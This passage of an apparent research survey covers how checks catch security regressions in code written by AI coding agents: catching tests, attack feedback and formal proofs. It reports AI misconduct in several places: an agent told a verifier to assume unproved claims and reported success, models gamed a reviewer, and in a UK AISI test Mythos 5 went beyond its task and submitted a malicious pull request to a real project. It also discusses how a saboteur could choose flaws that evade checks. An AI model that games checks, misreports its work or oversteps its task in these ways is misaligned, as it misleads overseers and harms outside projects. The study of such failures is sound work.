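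Nobody has measured how often this happens with security regressions, but Naziri and colleagues had a model trace where the agent got the properties for 500 of its tests. They estimated that 78 percent of all the tests took their property from documentation and 14 percent from code. For the two programs that serve language models, the share from code was 38 percent. The documentation figure includes documentation inside the code, and an agent that changes a function may rewrite its description at the same time.

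Jing and colleagues found that in 22 of the 160 missed bugs, the agent made a related error by using the faulty library to judge the library's own output. A test that compares two functions can't catch a fault they share. For instance, a test might save a value and load it again with the same library, and pass because both steps contain matching mistakes.

Agents can also mistake a design decision for a bug. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported that a class in the Python package requests didn't behave like an ordinary dictionary, though its name suggested it would. A maintainer had explained years earlier that it wasn't supposed to. An agent can't tell from the code alone whether the developers intended a strange result, or whether a missing check was ever there.

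PBT-Bench tests a favourable case in this respect, because it puts bugs in the code but leaves the documentation correct. A team can create similar conditions by writing its security properties before an agent starts work and requiring a person to approve any change to them. If nobody has written a rule down, the code as it was before the agent changed it may be the only record of what it used to reject.

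## Can tests written for a single change catch its faults before merging?

A tool can write tests for one proposed change, run them on the code from before and after the change, and report where the results differ. It then needs a way to tell whether each difference is a fault or intended.

### Hardening tests and catching tests

Most test generators write tests that pass on the current code, and the project keeps them to detect later mistakes. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call these hardening tests. A catching test has the opposite job, which is to fail on a faulty change before anyone merges it. The definitions rely on an oracle, meaning whatever settles what the correct result of a test is. For a test t and a version R of the program:

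- t is a hardening test for R if it passes on R and there is a possible next version on which it would fail, and rightly so.
- t is a weak catching test for R if it fails on R.
- t is a strong catching test for R if it fails on R and the oracle agrees that it should.

To catch a regression, the test must also pass on the version just before R, called its parent:

passes(t, parent(R)) and fails(t, R) and oracle(t, R) = fail.

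A test of this kind for the document service could be:

```python
def test_expired_share():
    doc = Document(owner="Ann", shares={"Ben": Share(expiry=10)})
    assert not allow("Ben", doc, 12)
```

The test passes on the original function and fails on the simplified one. If it had been in the project before the agent's edit, it would have been a hardening test that later caught the regression.

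A hardening test written after the edit can do harm, because its author may take the faulty result as correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured this with ordinary bugs. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests to three Python projects, kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while 2.4 to 4.8 percent did the reverse and exposed the fault. Ordinary generators would have discarded the tests that exposed the fault, since they keep only tests that pass. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that had passed only on the faulty code still did so.

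Writing the tests before the code avoids this problem. In Al Mamun and Uddin's *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a model writes one functional test and one security test from the task description, and then a model writes the code. Repairs based on these tests raised the share of working and secure solutions by at most 6.7 percent, mostly by restoring lost functions. The tasks were short and asked for new code, so there was no earlier version to compare it with.

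### A difference is not yet a fault

A tool that can run the earlier version doesn't need to be given the right answer. It can call `allow("Ben", doc, 12)` on both versions and report that the original returns False and the simplified one returns True. The test inputs must still include an expired share, which a random generator like those in property-based testing could supply.

The two answers don't show whether the difference is a regression, because that depends on what the team wanted. If the pull request is titled "Simplify allow()", nobody asked for a change in behaviour, so the difference is probably a regression. If it were titled "Keep shares until the owner removes them", the code, the test and the two answers would be the same, but the new answer would be the one the team wanted.

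The comparison also can't be made when the change adds something new. Suppose a new export button doesn't call `allow`. The old version has no such button, so a test of it can't run there. Harman and colleagues treat tests that catch faults in new functionality as a separate type.

### Inferring what a change is for

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a system that uses a pull request's text to judge whether changes in the code's behavior were intended. Testora prompts a language model to write short programs that use the changed functions, runs them on the code before and after the change, and discards differences that disappear on a second run. It then uses a model to check whether the pull request's title, description and commit messages account for the remaining differences.

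According to its description, one pull request to the scientific library SciPy added support for another kind of array to a function that computes entropy. It also changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The description gave no reason for a different result, so Testora correctly reported the change. Another pull request changed a result only in its last decimal places, and Testora accepted the difference because the description said precision would improve.

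Testora found 19 regressions in four Python projects. Each pull request took about 12 minutes to check and cost about $0.003. Testora often misjudged whether a difference in behaviour was intended. Its precision in identifying unintended differences was 58 percent and its recall was 60 percent, so it accepted about four in ten of the unintended differences that its own tests had exposed.

ORION, the system in Fu, Qi and colleagues' *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026), uses the change's intention earlier. Before writing any test, it has a model list which behaviour the change should preserve and which it should alter. On 154 Python pull requests, half of which had caused a known regression, its precision was 59 percent and its recall 64 percent, while Testora's recall was 23 percent. When the researchers had the model write tests straight from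 the diff, ORION's recall fell to 26 percent. Hiding the stated intention from the final judgement made little difference. So a change's description seems more useful for deciding what to test than for explaining a difference afterwards.

The recall figure is somewhat generous, because for 11 of the 49 regressions ORION flagged, its evidence did not clearly match the fault the developers had reported. The counts also imply that ORION raised false alarms on 44 percent of the sound pull requests. Yet when Fu and colleagues ran it on 1,459 recently merged pull requests, it gave only 28 warnings, a difference they don't explain. Nine of the warnings pointed to plausible new bugs, and maintainers confirmed eight. The researchers don't classify any of these bugs as a security flaw.

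The intent behind a pull request is harder to infer when an agent wrote it, because the agent usually writes the description as well as the code. An agent that overlooked the expiry rule might honestly write that `allow` now "admits everyone on the share list", and a tool would then treat the loss of the expiry check as intended. The person's original request would be better evidence of intent, but neither Testora nor ORION was designed to rely on it.

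### Meta's deployment

Meta has run catching tests on its own backend code since September 2025. Meta (2026) presents them as a response to agents' faster output, because the tests are disposable and nobody has to review or maintain them. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

Generating many tests for every change would cost too much, so a program trained on past changes picks the riskiest changes from the previous day. Two methods then write tests for them overnight, on spare computing capacity. The simpler method, "dodgy diff", treats the change as a bug and asks a language model for tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

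The "intent-aware" method infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary. It lists mistakes that someone with that purpose could make and plants each one in a copy of the parent version. It then writes tests that pass on the parent but fail on the planted mistake, and runs them on the real change. For the change "Simplify allow()", an obvious mistake to plant is a missing expiry check, and a test that detects it would also fail on the agent's edit.

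Becker and colleagues compared both methods with tests that Meta's older generators produced without seeing the change. A weak catch is a test that passes before the change and fails after it, whether or not the change is faulty.

| How the tests arose | Tests | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed hardening tests, kept by chance | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Hardening tests without further guidance | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% |
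| Hardening tests guided by coverage or planted faults | 2,194 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
| All | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% |

Only 2,432 of the 22,126 tests came from the two deployed methods. Becker and colleagues report that these methods produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening tests do. The ratio is that high only against guided hardening tests, and it falls to about 2.3 when unguided ones are included. The intent-aware method did better than dodgy diff, with a weak catch for 7.9 percent of the changes it wrote tests for, compared with 4.0 percent.

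Most weak catches are false alarms, so Meta filters them in two ways. A rule-based program checks for signs of a bad test, such as a crashed test server or a badly built stand-in for another component. It also raises the score of suspicious differences, including any change in behaviour during a refactoring. Three language models separately assess whether the failure is unexpected given the purpose of the change. Discarding the lowest-scoring cases cut the work for human checkers by about 70 percent. In a sample of 600 cases, over 98 percent of those the models marked as false alarms were marked correctly, but Becker and colleagues note that almost all the cases were false alarms.

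People then decided which of the remaining cases to raise. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, they sent chat messages to 41 engineers, describing the changed behaviour and asking whether it was intended. For the document service, they might write that a user with an expired share used to be refused access and now gets in. An engineer can answer that without reading test code, and dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

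Eight of the 41 warnings (19.5 percent) were real faults, and four of these would have caused serious failures in production. Two of the other four led engineers to add defensive code, and the changes that triggered the last two were abandoned. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 34 percent. People had also already selected these warnings, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse.

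The comparison of methods took place mainly in November, after the messages, so these figures don't track a single set of tests from 22,126 down to eight faults. They also don't show how many faults the tests missed. Becker and colleagues don't say how many of the eight faults concerned security, or what the four serious ones were. They mention access control only in their list of suspicious patterns, which includes an unexpected change in access for a role that the edited code doesn't specifically affect. The deployment is good evidence that catching tests can stop serious faults without taking too much of engineers' time, but it gives no detection rate for lost protections.

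### Returning a successful attack to the agent

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), Le, Jang and colleagues test security directly. Their system, FALCON, attacks a proposed patch and returns any successful attack to the coding agent as a counterexample, a concrete input on which the code misbehaves.

In FALCON, an attacker model writes five to ten scripts for each function or class the agent changed, and each script calls that code with hostile input. The scripts don't specify the correct result. FALCON runs them in isolation and records what the program does. It reports a violation if the program crashes with a memory error or if the record matches one of 21 fixed rules, for example because the program returned a file from outside the permitted folder. Automatic checks remove scripts that replace the function under attack or perform the harmful action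 themselves (about 11 percent of scripts), and a language model then judges the records that the rules leave undecided. For each violation, the agent receives the input, the record and the reason it was judged a violation, and revises its patch, for up to five rounds.

Le and colleagues compared this feedback with three alternatives on 119 short tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini writing all the code. Each alternative had its own measure of how many programs were secure, while hidden tests measured how many actually worked and were secure.

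| Feedback to the model | Gain by its own measure | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| The scanner CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model's review of the source code | 16.0 points | None |
| A model's tests, with expected answers | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

In the last two rows, the model learned to pass review without making the code safer, so a team that saw only the reviewer's verdicts would have thought the process was working.

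The gains were much smaller on the 186 SusVibes tasks, in which agents rebuild a missing feature in a real project. These are averages over three agent programs:

| Model | Working, without and with FALCON | Working and secure, without and with FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% → 46.6% | 12.4% → 17.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% → 71.0% | 20.3% → 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% → 63.6% | 19.0% → 22.2% |
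| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% → 82.6% | 20.8% → 24.9% |

Security improved without a loss of function, which stronger security prompts had not achieved on the same benchmark. No agent in this experiment got additional rounds with a different kind of feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

After up to five rounds of attack and repair with FALCON, nearly two thirds of the working solutions from GPT-5.4 in the agent program OpenCode were still insecure. The number of tasks with secure code rose from 53 (28.49 percent) without FALCON to 61 (32.80 percent) with it, while the number with working code rose from 173 (93.01 percent) to 174 (93.55 percent).

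Finding the right attack seems harder than recognising a successful one. When Le and colleagues supplied attack inputs with known outcomes from the short tasks, FALCON judged up to 98.7 percent of the results correctly. A patch that survives has withstood only the scripts that the attacker tried. The rule for unauthorised access also requires the task to specify who is unauthorised, and "Simplify allow()" doesn't. A script could show Ben opening the document at time 12, but the record alone would not show that this is wrong. Running the same script on the old function would reveal the error, but FALCON doesn't make that comparison.

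In every SusVibes run, the same model wrote the code, devised the attacks and judged the undecided records, in separate calls, so the gains can't come from a stronger model helping a weaker one. But the model may overlook the same flaw, such as a login session that never expires, both when writing the code and when devising attacks, and the loop would then end with a clean result. The benchmark's hidden tests can still expose such a flaw, so the published scores aren't inflated, but a team without hidden tests would see only the clean result.

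Le and colleagues tried three models as attackers on short programs written by GPT-5.4. With five to ten scripts per target, GPT-5.4 itself produced an apparently successful attack on 36 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.2 on 34 percent and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 28 percent. GPT-5.4 was thus the most effective attacker of its own code, but these totals don't show whether the other two models found flaws it missed.

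## What can formal verification guarantee about a change?

Formal verification can cover every possible input, while attack scripts and generated tests try only some of them. A tool called a verifier translates the program and its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, into logical formulas. It then checks whether any input could make the program break the specification. A proof that the document service follows its access rule would hold for every user, document and time, including the case of the expired share that the three original tests left out.

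### Proving the sharing rule

The specification of a function usually consists of a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees in return. For `allow`, the precondition could be that every share has an expiry time. The postcondition is the access rule:

the result is True if and only if u owns d, or d has a share for u with t < expiry.

The verifier uses the code and the specification to derive proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to be correct. It passes them to an automatic solver such as Z3, which Blain and Noiseux used to find integer overflows. The solver searches for values that make an obligation false.

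Let o mean that u owns d, s that d has a share for u, and e the expiry time of that share. The simplified function returns "o or s", so the solver looks for values with

(o or s) ≠ (o or (s and t < e)).

If o is true, both sides are true, so a violation can occur only when o is false. That leaves s ≠ (s and t < e), which holds exactly when s is true and t ≥ e. The solver could return a document that Ann owns, a share for Ben that expires at time 0, and a request from Ben at time 0. A property-based test might generate the same case by chance, but the solver derives it from the formula, so the number of users in the service makes no difference.

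For the original function, both sides are the same formula, so no values can make them differ. The solver confirms this, which proves the obligation.

Loops make proofs harder because a solver can't try every possible number of repetitions. Suppose the service kept its shares in a list, and `allow` searched the list for one that lets the user in. The developer would have to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each repetition. The invariant could be that no share examined so far gives u access at time t. This is true at the start because no shares have been examined. It stays true as the loop continues because the loop only moves past shares that don't give access. At the end of the list, the invariant covers every share, so refusing access is correct. Invariants can also describe stored data. If every share must have an expiry time,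 each function that creates or edits a share must preserve that condition.

Solvers sometimes find neither a proof nor a counterexample. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) shows that the verifier Dafny can't prove on its own that adding up a list from the left gives the same total as adding it up from the right. A failed proof can therefore be a false alarm about a correct change. Someone then has to supply the missing steps, or write the proof for an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, which checks each step.

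### Proofs that run on every change

Amazon used proofs to check s2n, its open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The proofs cover the random number generator, the handshake (the exchange of messages that opens a connection), and HMAC, which lets a recipient check that a message is unaltered and comes from someone with the right key. From November 2016, a server reran the proofs alongside the tests on every pull request and flagged a failed proof the same way as a failed test. In roughly the first year, the proofs ran 956 times, and engineers had to update them by hand only three times. Edits inside a function usually required no proof update, because the specification describes what the function computes, not how.

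Such a check could in principle have stopped Debian's change to OpenSSL if someone had first written a specification of the generator. The change removed the line that mixed new data into the pool, so a proof that the code met the specification would have failed.

For each hash function, the HMAC proof covers every possible key and message, but only at three key lengths and six message lengths. The engineers chose these lengths to exercise every branch of the code. The proof also assumes that the hash functions work. To check the proofs, the engineers planted realistic mistakes in the code and confirmed that the proofs failed. Work on the handshake proof revealed a bug in the existing code, which the developers fixed.

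The HMAC and random number proofs each took about three months of engineering, and the handshake proof took eight. The HMAC proof let people reason about three lines of specification instead of 103 lines of code, according to *Proving Amazon's s2n correct* by Galois, which worked with Amazon on the proofs. HCSS's *Verification is Engineering* (2020), a conference talk summary, reports that coverage had grown from about 200 lines of Amazon's code to nearly 3,000, with a huge increase in the work needed to change code and maintain proofs. The figure of three updates in the first year therefore applies to a small, stable piece of software.

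### Cedar: a proved model and tested code

Amazon's Cedar is a language for access rules like the one in the document service. Developers write the rules as policies, separate from the application, and an engine allows or denies each request. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a simple model of the engine in Lean and proved seven properties of it. For example, the engine denies a request if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it, and the order of the policies makes no difference. Another property is that policies accepted by the validator, which checks them before use, never cause type errors, such as comparing a number with a name.

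The proofs cover only the Lean model, but customers run a separate, full-featured version in Rust that is about ten times as long. To check the Rust version, the team fed millions of random policies and requests to both versions every day and looked for different answers. They also used property-based tests on the Rust code, including parts that the model leaves out.

| Method | What it examined | Bugs found |
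|---|---|---|
| Modelling and proof | The Lean model of the validator | 4 |
| Random comparison | Whether the Rust code and the model agree | 10 |
| Property-based tests | The Rust parser, formatter and validator | 11 |

Proof and testing each caught faults that the other missed. One of the four bugs found through proof made the validator run forever on certain policies, and random tests had almost no chance of generating such a policy. Random tests comparing the model with the implementation found faults in both. For example, the model wrongly rejected an internet address.

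Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. One was in the Rust code for `in`, the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. A policy can use `in` to decide who may read a list, so the bug was in code that decides access. It was there even though the proofs about the model were valid. The developers have since fixed it.

Cedar can also compare two versions of a set of policies. It translates both into formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If the sharing rule were a Cedar policy, this search would return Ben's expired share. Nobody would need to write a separate specification, because the old policy serves as one. If the solver finds no such request, that proves the two versions always give the same answer.

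Equivalence proofs suit refactoring, where behaviour should stay the same. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary programs by having agents look for a faster version and prove it equivalent to the existing one. A version proved equivalent still has any flaws the old one had, and the proof fails whenever a change is meant to alter behaviour.

### Security software written and proved by agents

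People wrote the s2n and Cedar proofs, but in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), coding agents wrote security software together with its specifications and proofs. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and worked in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for formal proof. The software includes encryption algorithms and programs for several network protocols, such as TLS and SSH. The verifier proved 49,280 obligations, about a tenth of which (5,039) belong to a data structure whose code and specification people had written. The project also ran 1,600 tests.

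The number of obligations is a poor guide to how much each proof guarantees. For the standard hash functions, the cipher AES and the key-exchange function X25519, the proofs establish that the code computes the right result. For the network protocols and the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, they establish only that the program never overflows a number, reads outside its memory or uses data it hasn't initialised, which doesn't rule out errors such as giving the wrong person access.

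A human supervisor set the direction, reviewed the specifications and decided when to try a different prover, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. For one of them, the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, Philipp compares about six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer needed for a similar program and proof. Supervision therefore took about a fortieth of the developer's time, or a twentieth after allowing for review and for the instructions the agents worked from. Philipp acknowledges that a single comparison is only a rough guide.

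Some faults remained after the verifier had proved every obligation. FrodoKEM comes in several strengths, and the agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the weakest. Official test examples for the stronger versions exposed the error. In the SSH program, the agent swapped two inputs, H and X, when deriving the keys for a session:

- required: key = hash(K, H, X, session ID)
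- written: key = hash(K, X, H, session ID)

The opening exchange with OpenSSH appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet didn't decrypt correctly. The specification didn't mention the order of the inputs to the key derivation, so no proof obligation covered it. The fault was exposed only because OpenSSH is independent software. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and decrypted each other's packets.

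The agent also tampered with the check. When it couldn't prove some obligations in an early module, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid this. Later, an agent instead excluded code from the proof in many places. Some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the proof, so Philipp can't ban exclusions automatically and relies on written rules and human review.

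### Returning verifier errors to the agent

Agents need more than one attempt to produce code that passes verification, and the verifier's error messages seem to matter more than the extra attempts. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote Java controllers for three robots. Their system extracts a model from the Java code, checks the model with three verifiers and turns any errors into instructions for the next attempt.

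| Feedback | Runs | Fully verified |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 30 | 0 |
| Errors from compiling the code and extracting the model | 15 | 0 |
| The same errors plus those from the verifiers | 15 | 15 |

The first row is a weak baseline because 11 of the 30 programs didn't compile. The second is better, although those runs stopped as soon as the code passed the checks the agent could see. Five of them stopped after one attempt. The other ten made two attempts, as most of the successful runs did, and still failed at least one verifier.

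The proofs concern the extracted model, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the meaning of the Java code. The properties were also mainly about the robots never getting stuck, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would protect access checks.

Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, built an agent that looks up known results in Rocq and revises its proof after each error. It proved 30.9 percent of a set of statements needed to verify small programs. That is about three times the rate of the weakest of five earlier tools, but only about a tenth higher than the rate of the strongest, which proved roughly 28 percent.

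### The falling cost of proof

Proofs about whole systems used to take years. Tu and colleagues estimate that verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 22 person-years. The proofs for the compiler CompCert took six person-years and were eight times as long as the compiler.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random data and watch for crashes. For each library, Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The proofs run to about 180 million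 lines of Rocq. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files.

Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof, because Rocq checks them. But this kind of proof would not rule out the simplified sharing function, which lets Ben in without misusing any memory. A tool can specify automatically that a program must avoid memory errors, because almost every program should. The rule that shares expire is specific to one service, so somebody has to state it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the right specification. They write for a company that sells verification services, but the experiments support their argument.

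### A specification without the expiry rule

Suppose the team's specification says only that a reader must own the document or have a share for it:

allow(u, d, t) only if u owns d or d has a share for u.

The solver now looks for a case in which the simplified function returns True and this condition is false:

(o or s) and not (o or s).

No values satisfy this contradiction, so the verifier accepts the faulty change. It also accepts the original function, because "o or s" is true whenever "o or (s and t < e)" is true. Both proofs are valid, and neither shows that one version ignores the expiry time. An agent allowed to edit the specification could get the same result by removing the expiry condition from both the code and the specification.

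Language models often write specifications with gaps like this. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. The model's specification ruled out only pairs of even numbers, so it accepted 3 and 6. An early version of Wei and colleagues' system generated some empty obligations, which were true of any program, so the verifiers passed them without proving anything. The researchers strengthened the obligations and added a check for empty ones.

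Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the problem in *SWE-Proof*. They wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found counterexamples to about a quarter of the patches by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed every hidden test. When they gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0 to 95.1 percent. When the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it did no better than without verification.

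Only 56 percent of the model's specifications passed an audit. The true rate may be lower, because the paper also reports pass rates of 49 percent for resolved issues and 8 percent for unresolved ones, which together imply an overall rate below half. Most of the rejected specifications covered only part of the required behaviour, like the sharing rule without the expiry condition.

### Checking the specification

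The most common answer to this problem is human review. Philipp thinks the main duty left to people is checking the specification against the published standard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that this is usually a much smaller job than reading the proof. Reviewers still have to notice when a condition is missing, and most people in the Zurich experiment failed to notice one missing from code. No study here measures whether a missing condition is easier to see in a short formal rule than in code.

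Researchers also test the specifications themselves. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the code from before the bug fix. They also changed one operator at a time in the correct code and checked that the altered versions no longer verified. AI auditors also tried to write wrong programs that the specification would accept. A team could test the sharing rule in the same way by deleting `now < share.expiry` from the original function and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't protect the expiry date. This test works only while the code still contains the check, so the team should run it before an agent edits the function.

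*Spec-Harness* (2026) shows how such a test can rank specifications. For a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, the verifier accepted both a weak specification and an empty one. Their scores, which are based on how many altered programs a specification rejects, were 0.36 for the weak one and 0.09 for the empty one, compared with 0.94 for a complete one. A low score shows that a specification is incomplete but doesn't identify the missing rule.

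Ordinary test examples can reveal that a specification is too weak. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes using a verifier to check whether a specification is strong enough to imply the known results of a program's tests. In several cases, the verifier had accepted the code but couldn't prove the test results because the specification was too weak. For the document service, the verifier would try to prove from the specification alone that Ben, whose share expired at time 10, can't read the document at time 12. If the specification lacked the expiry rule, the proof would fail, and the example would show why. Somebody still has to think of the example, but one correct example is enough, because once the rule is in the specification, the proof covers every other expired share.

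These checks don't help if an agent can later weaken the specification unnoticed, so changes to it need separate approval. Lean can also list every assumption a proof relies on, which would expose an agent that assumed what it couldn't prove. But that list doesn't reveal misleading definitions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition.

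A team can benefit from specifying only part of a program. *Intent Formalization* (2026) recommends starting where the intended behaviour is most likely to be ambiguous. Access rules are a natural choice, because they are often short and mistakes in them are serious.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof of `allow` assumes that the server's clock is right, that the login system has identified the user correctly, and that the rest of the program calls `allow` before it hands over a document. Like a test of `allow`, the proof would miss an export button that doesn't call `allow`. The team would need a specification of the whole service to catch that.

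Proofs also depend on assumptions about software they don't cover. The random numbers in Philipp's collection come from the operating system, so all 49,280 obligations would still be proved if that source had a fault like Debian's. Ma and colleagues used summaries of the existing functions each patch calls as assumptions, which they tested on random inputs but did not prove.

A compiler can also undo the guarantee by translating verified source code incorrectly. Anthropic avoided this risk by proving properties of the compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Both proofs still depend on an accurate description of the processor.

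Some security properties depend on how a program runs, not on what it returns. In the Django task from SusVibes, for example, the insecure login check differs from the secure one only in response time, so a proof that covers only the check's answers would accept both. Philipp tested for secret-dependent delays rather than proving their absence, using two tools and rejecting code that failed. The OpenSSH regression depended on timing in another way. A proof could have ruled it out only if its model of the program allowed the alarm to interrupt at any point.

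## What changes if a flaw is planted on purpose?

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections are for accidental flaws or imitations of them. The vulnerabilities that AI reviewers had to find in curl, Firefox and Airbnb's code were introduced by mistake, and researchers who planted flaws for experiments mostly imitated common mistakes. Someone who plants a flaw on purpose can design it to evade the checks, so the same rates may not apply.

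### Averages and choices

A programmer who forgets an expiry check does so without regard to who or what will inspect the code. Some of these mistakes are easy for a given check to find and others are hard. Its measured recall is an average over whatever mix of mistakes happens to occur. If a share wᵢ of accidental flaws belongs to type i, and the check finds a share rᵢ of that type, then

average recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

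Suppose a check finds 90 percent of type A flaws and 50 percent of type B flaws. If accidental flaws are split evenly between the two types, its recall is 70 percent. A saboteur who knows this can submit only type B flaws, which lowers recall to 50 percent even though the check hasn't changed. A second check would help less if it were also weak on type B.

A saboteur also faces constraints that don't apply to accidental flaws. A planted flaw has to be useful to somebody, which narrows the choice, and the saboteur may misjudge the checks. Detection can also end the sabotage. If a check had 50 percent recall and the team removed the saboteur at the first detection, an average of one flaw would get through before the removal. If the team instead treated every detected flaw as an honest mistake, 20 attempts would put about 10 flaws into the software.

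Planted flaws are hard to tell from accidental ones because agents write so many flaws by accident. On the SusVibes tasks, 57 percent of Fable 5.1's working solutions failed the security tests, and nobody suggests that this was deliberate. A saboteur that left a flaw in every solution would produce flaws only 1.75 times as often. If one agent in 1,000 were a saboteur, finding a flaw in an agent's work on such a task would raise the probability that the agent was a saboteur from 1 in 1,000 to less than 2 in 1,000. A team can still reject a flawed change without establishing intent, and a formal proof doesn't depend on the author's intentions either.

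### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a small open-source project whose compression software is part of many Linux systems. In early 2024 it contained a backdoor, code planted to give an outsider secret access to servers that accept remote logins through SSH.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while running routine performance tests. According to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor*, login attempts that should have failed immediately were taking about half a second longer than expected and using a surprising amount of processor time. Freund traced the delay to XZ and told a public security mailing list, where specialists were discussing the find by 29 March 2024 in the thread *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

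Freund wasn't looking for a security flaw, and apparently neither was Luciano Bello when duplicate primes led him to the Debian bug. In both cases, an attentive engineer investigated a side effect of the flaw. We can't calculate a detection rate from these cases, because unnoticed backdoors aren't recorded. Whoever planted the backdoor Freund found presumably didn't want the delay that led him to it, and a more careful saboteur might have avoided it.

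### A malicious pull request from an AI model

In July 2026, an AI model tried to plant malicious code in a real project without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity challenge. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

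| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a public open-source project and tried persistently to get it accepted. A human maintainer rejected it, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. UK AISI staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. They had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

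To measure the models' full abilities, UK AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. These configurations weren't available to the public. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

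The rejection shows that a maintainer can stop a malicious change from an AI model, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen. One detection in one attempt is statistically compatible with any true detection rate from 2.5 to 100 percent. The maintainer was judging a change from an unknown contributor, whereas a team's own coding agent submits work that someone requested. Reviewers in the Zurich experiments missed many accidental flaws even when asked to look for them. UK AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

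Mythos 5 attacked the project to complete its assignment. The incident did not involve an agent weakening the code its own user asked for, which would be a different behavior.

### Simulated versions of the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the behaviour was a fluke by placing eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Another model simulated the outside world, so no action reached a real person. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. When a model didn't try, they read its written reasoning to find out why.

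| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
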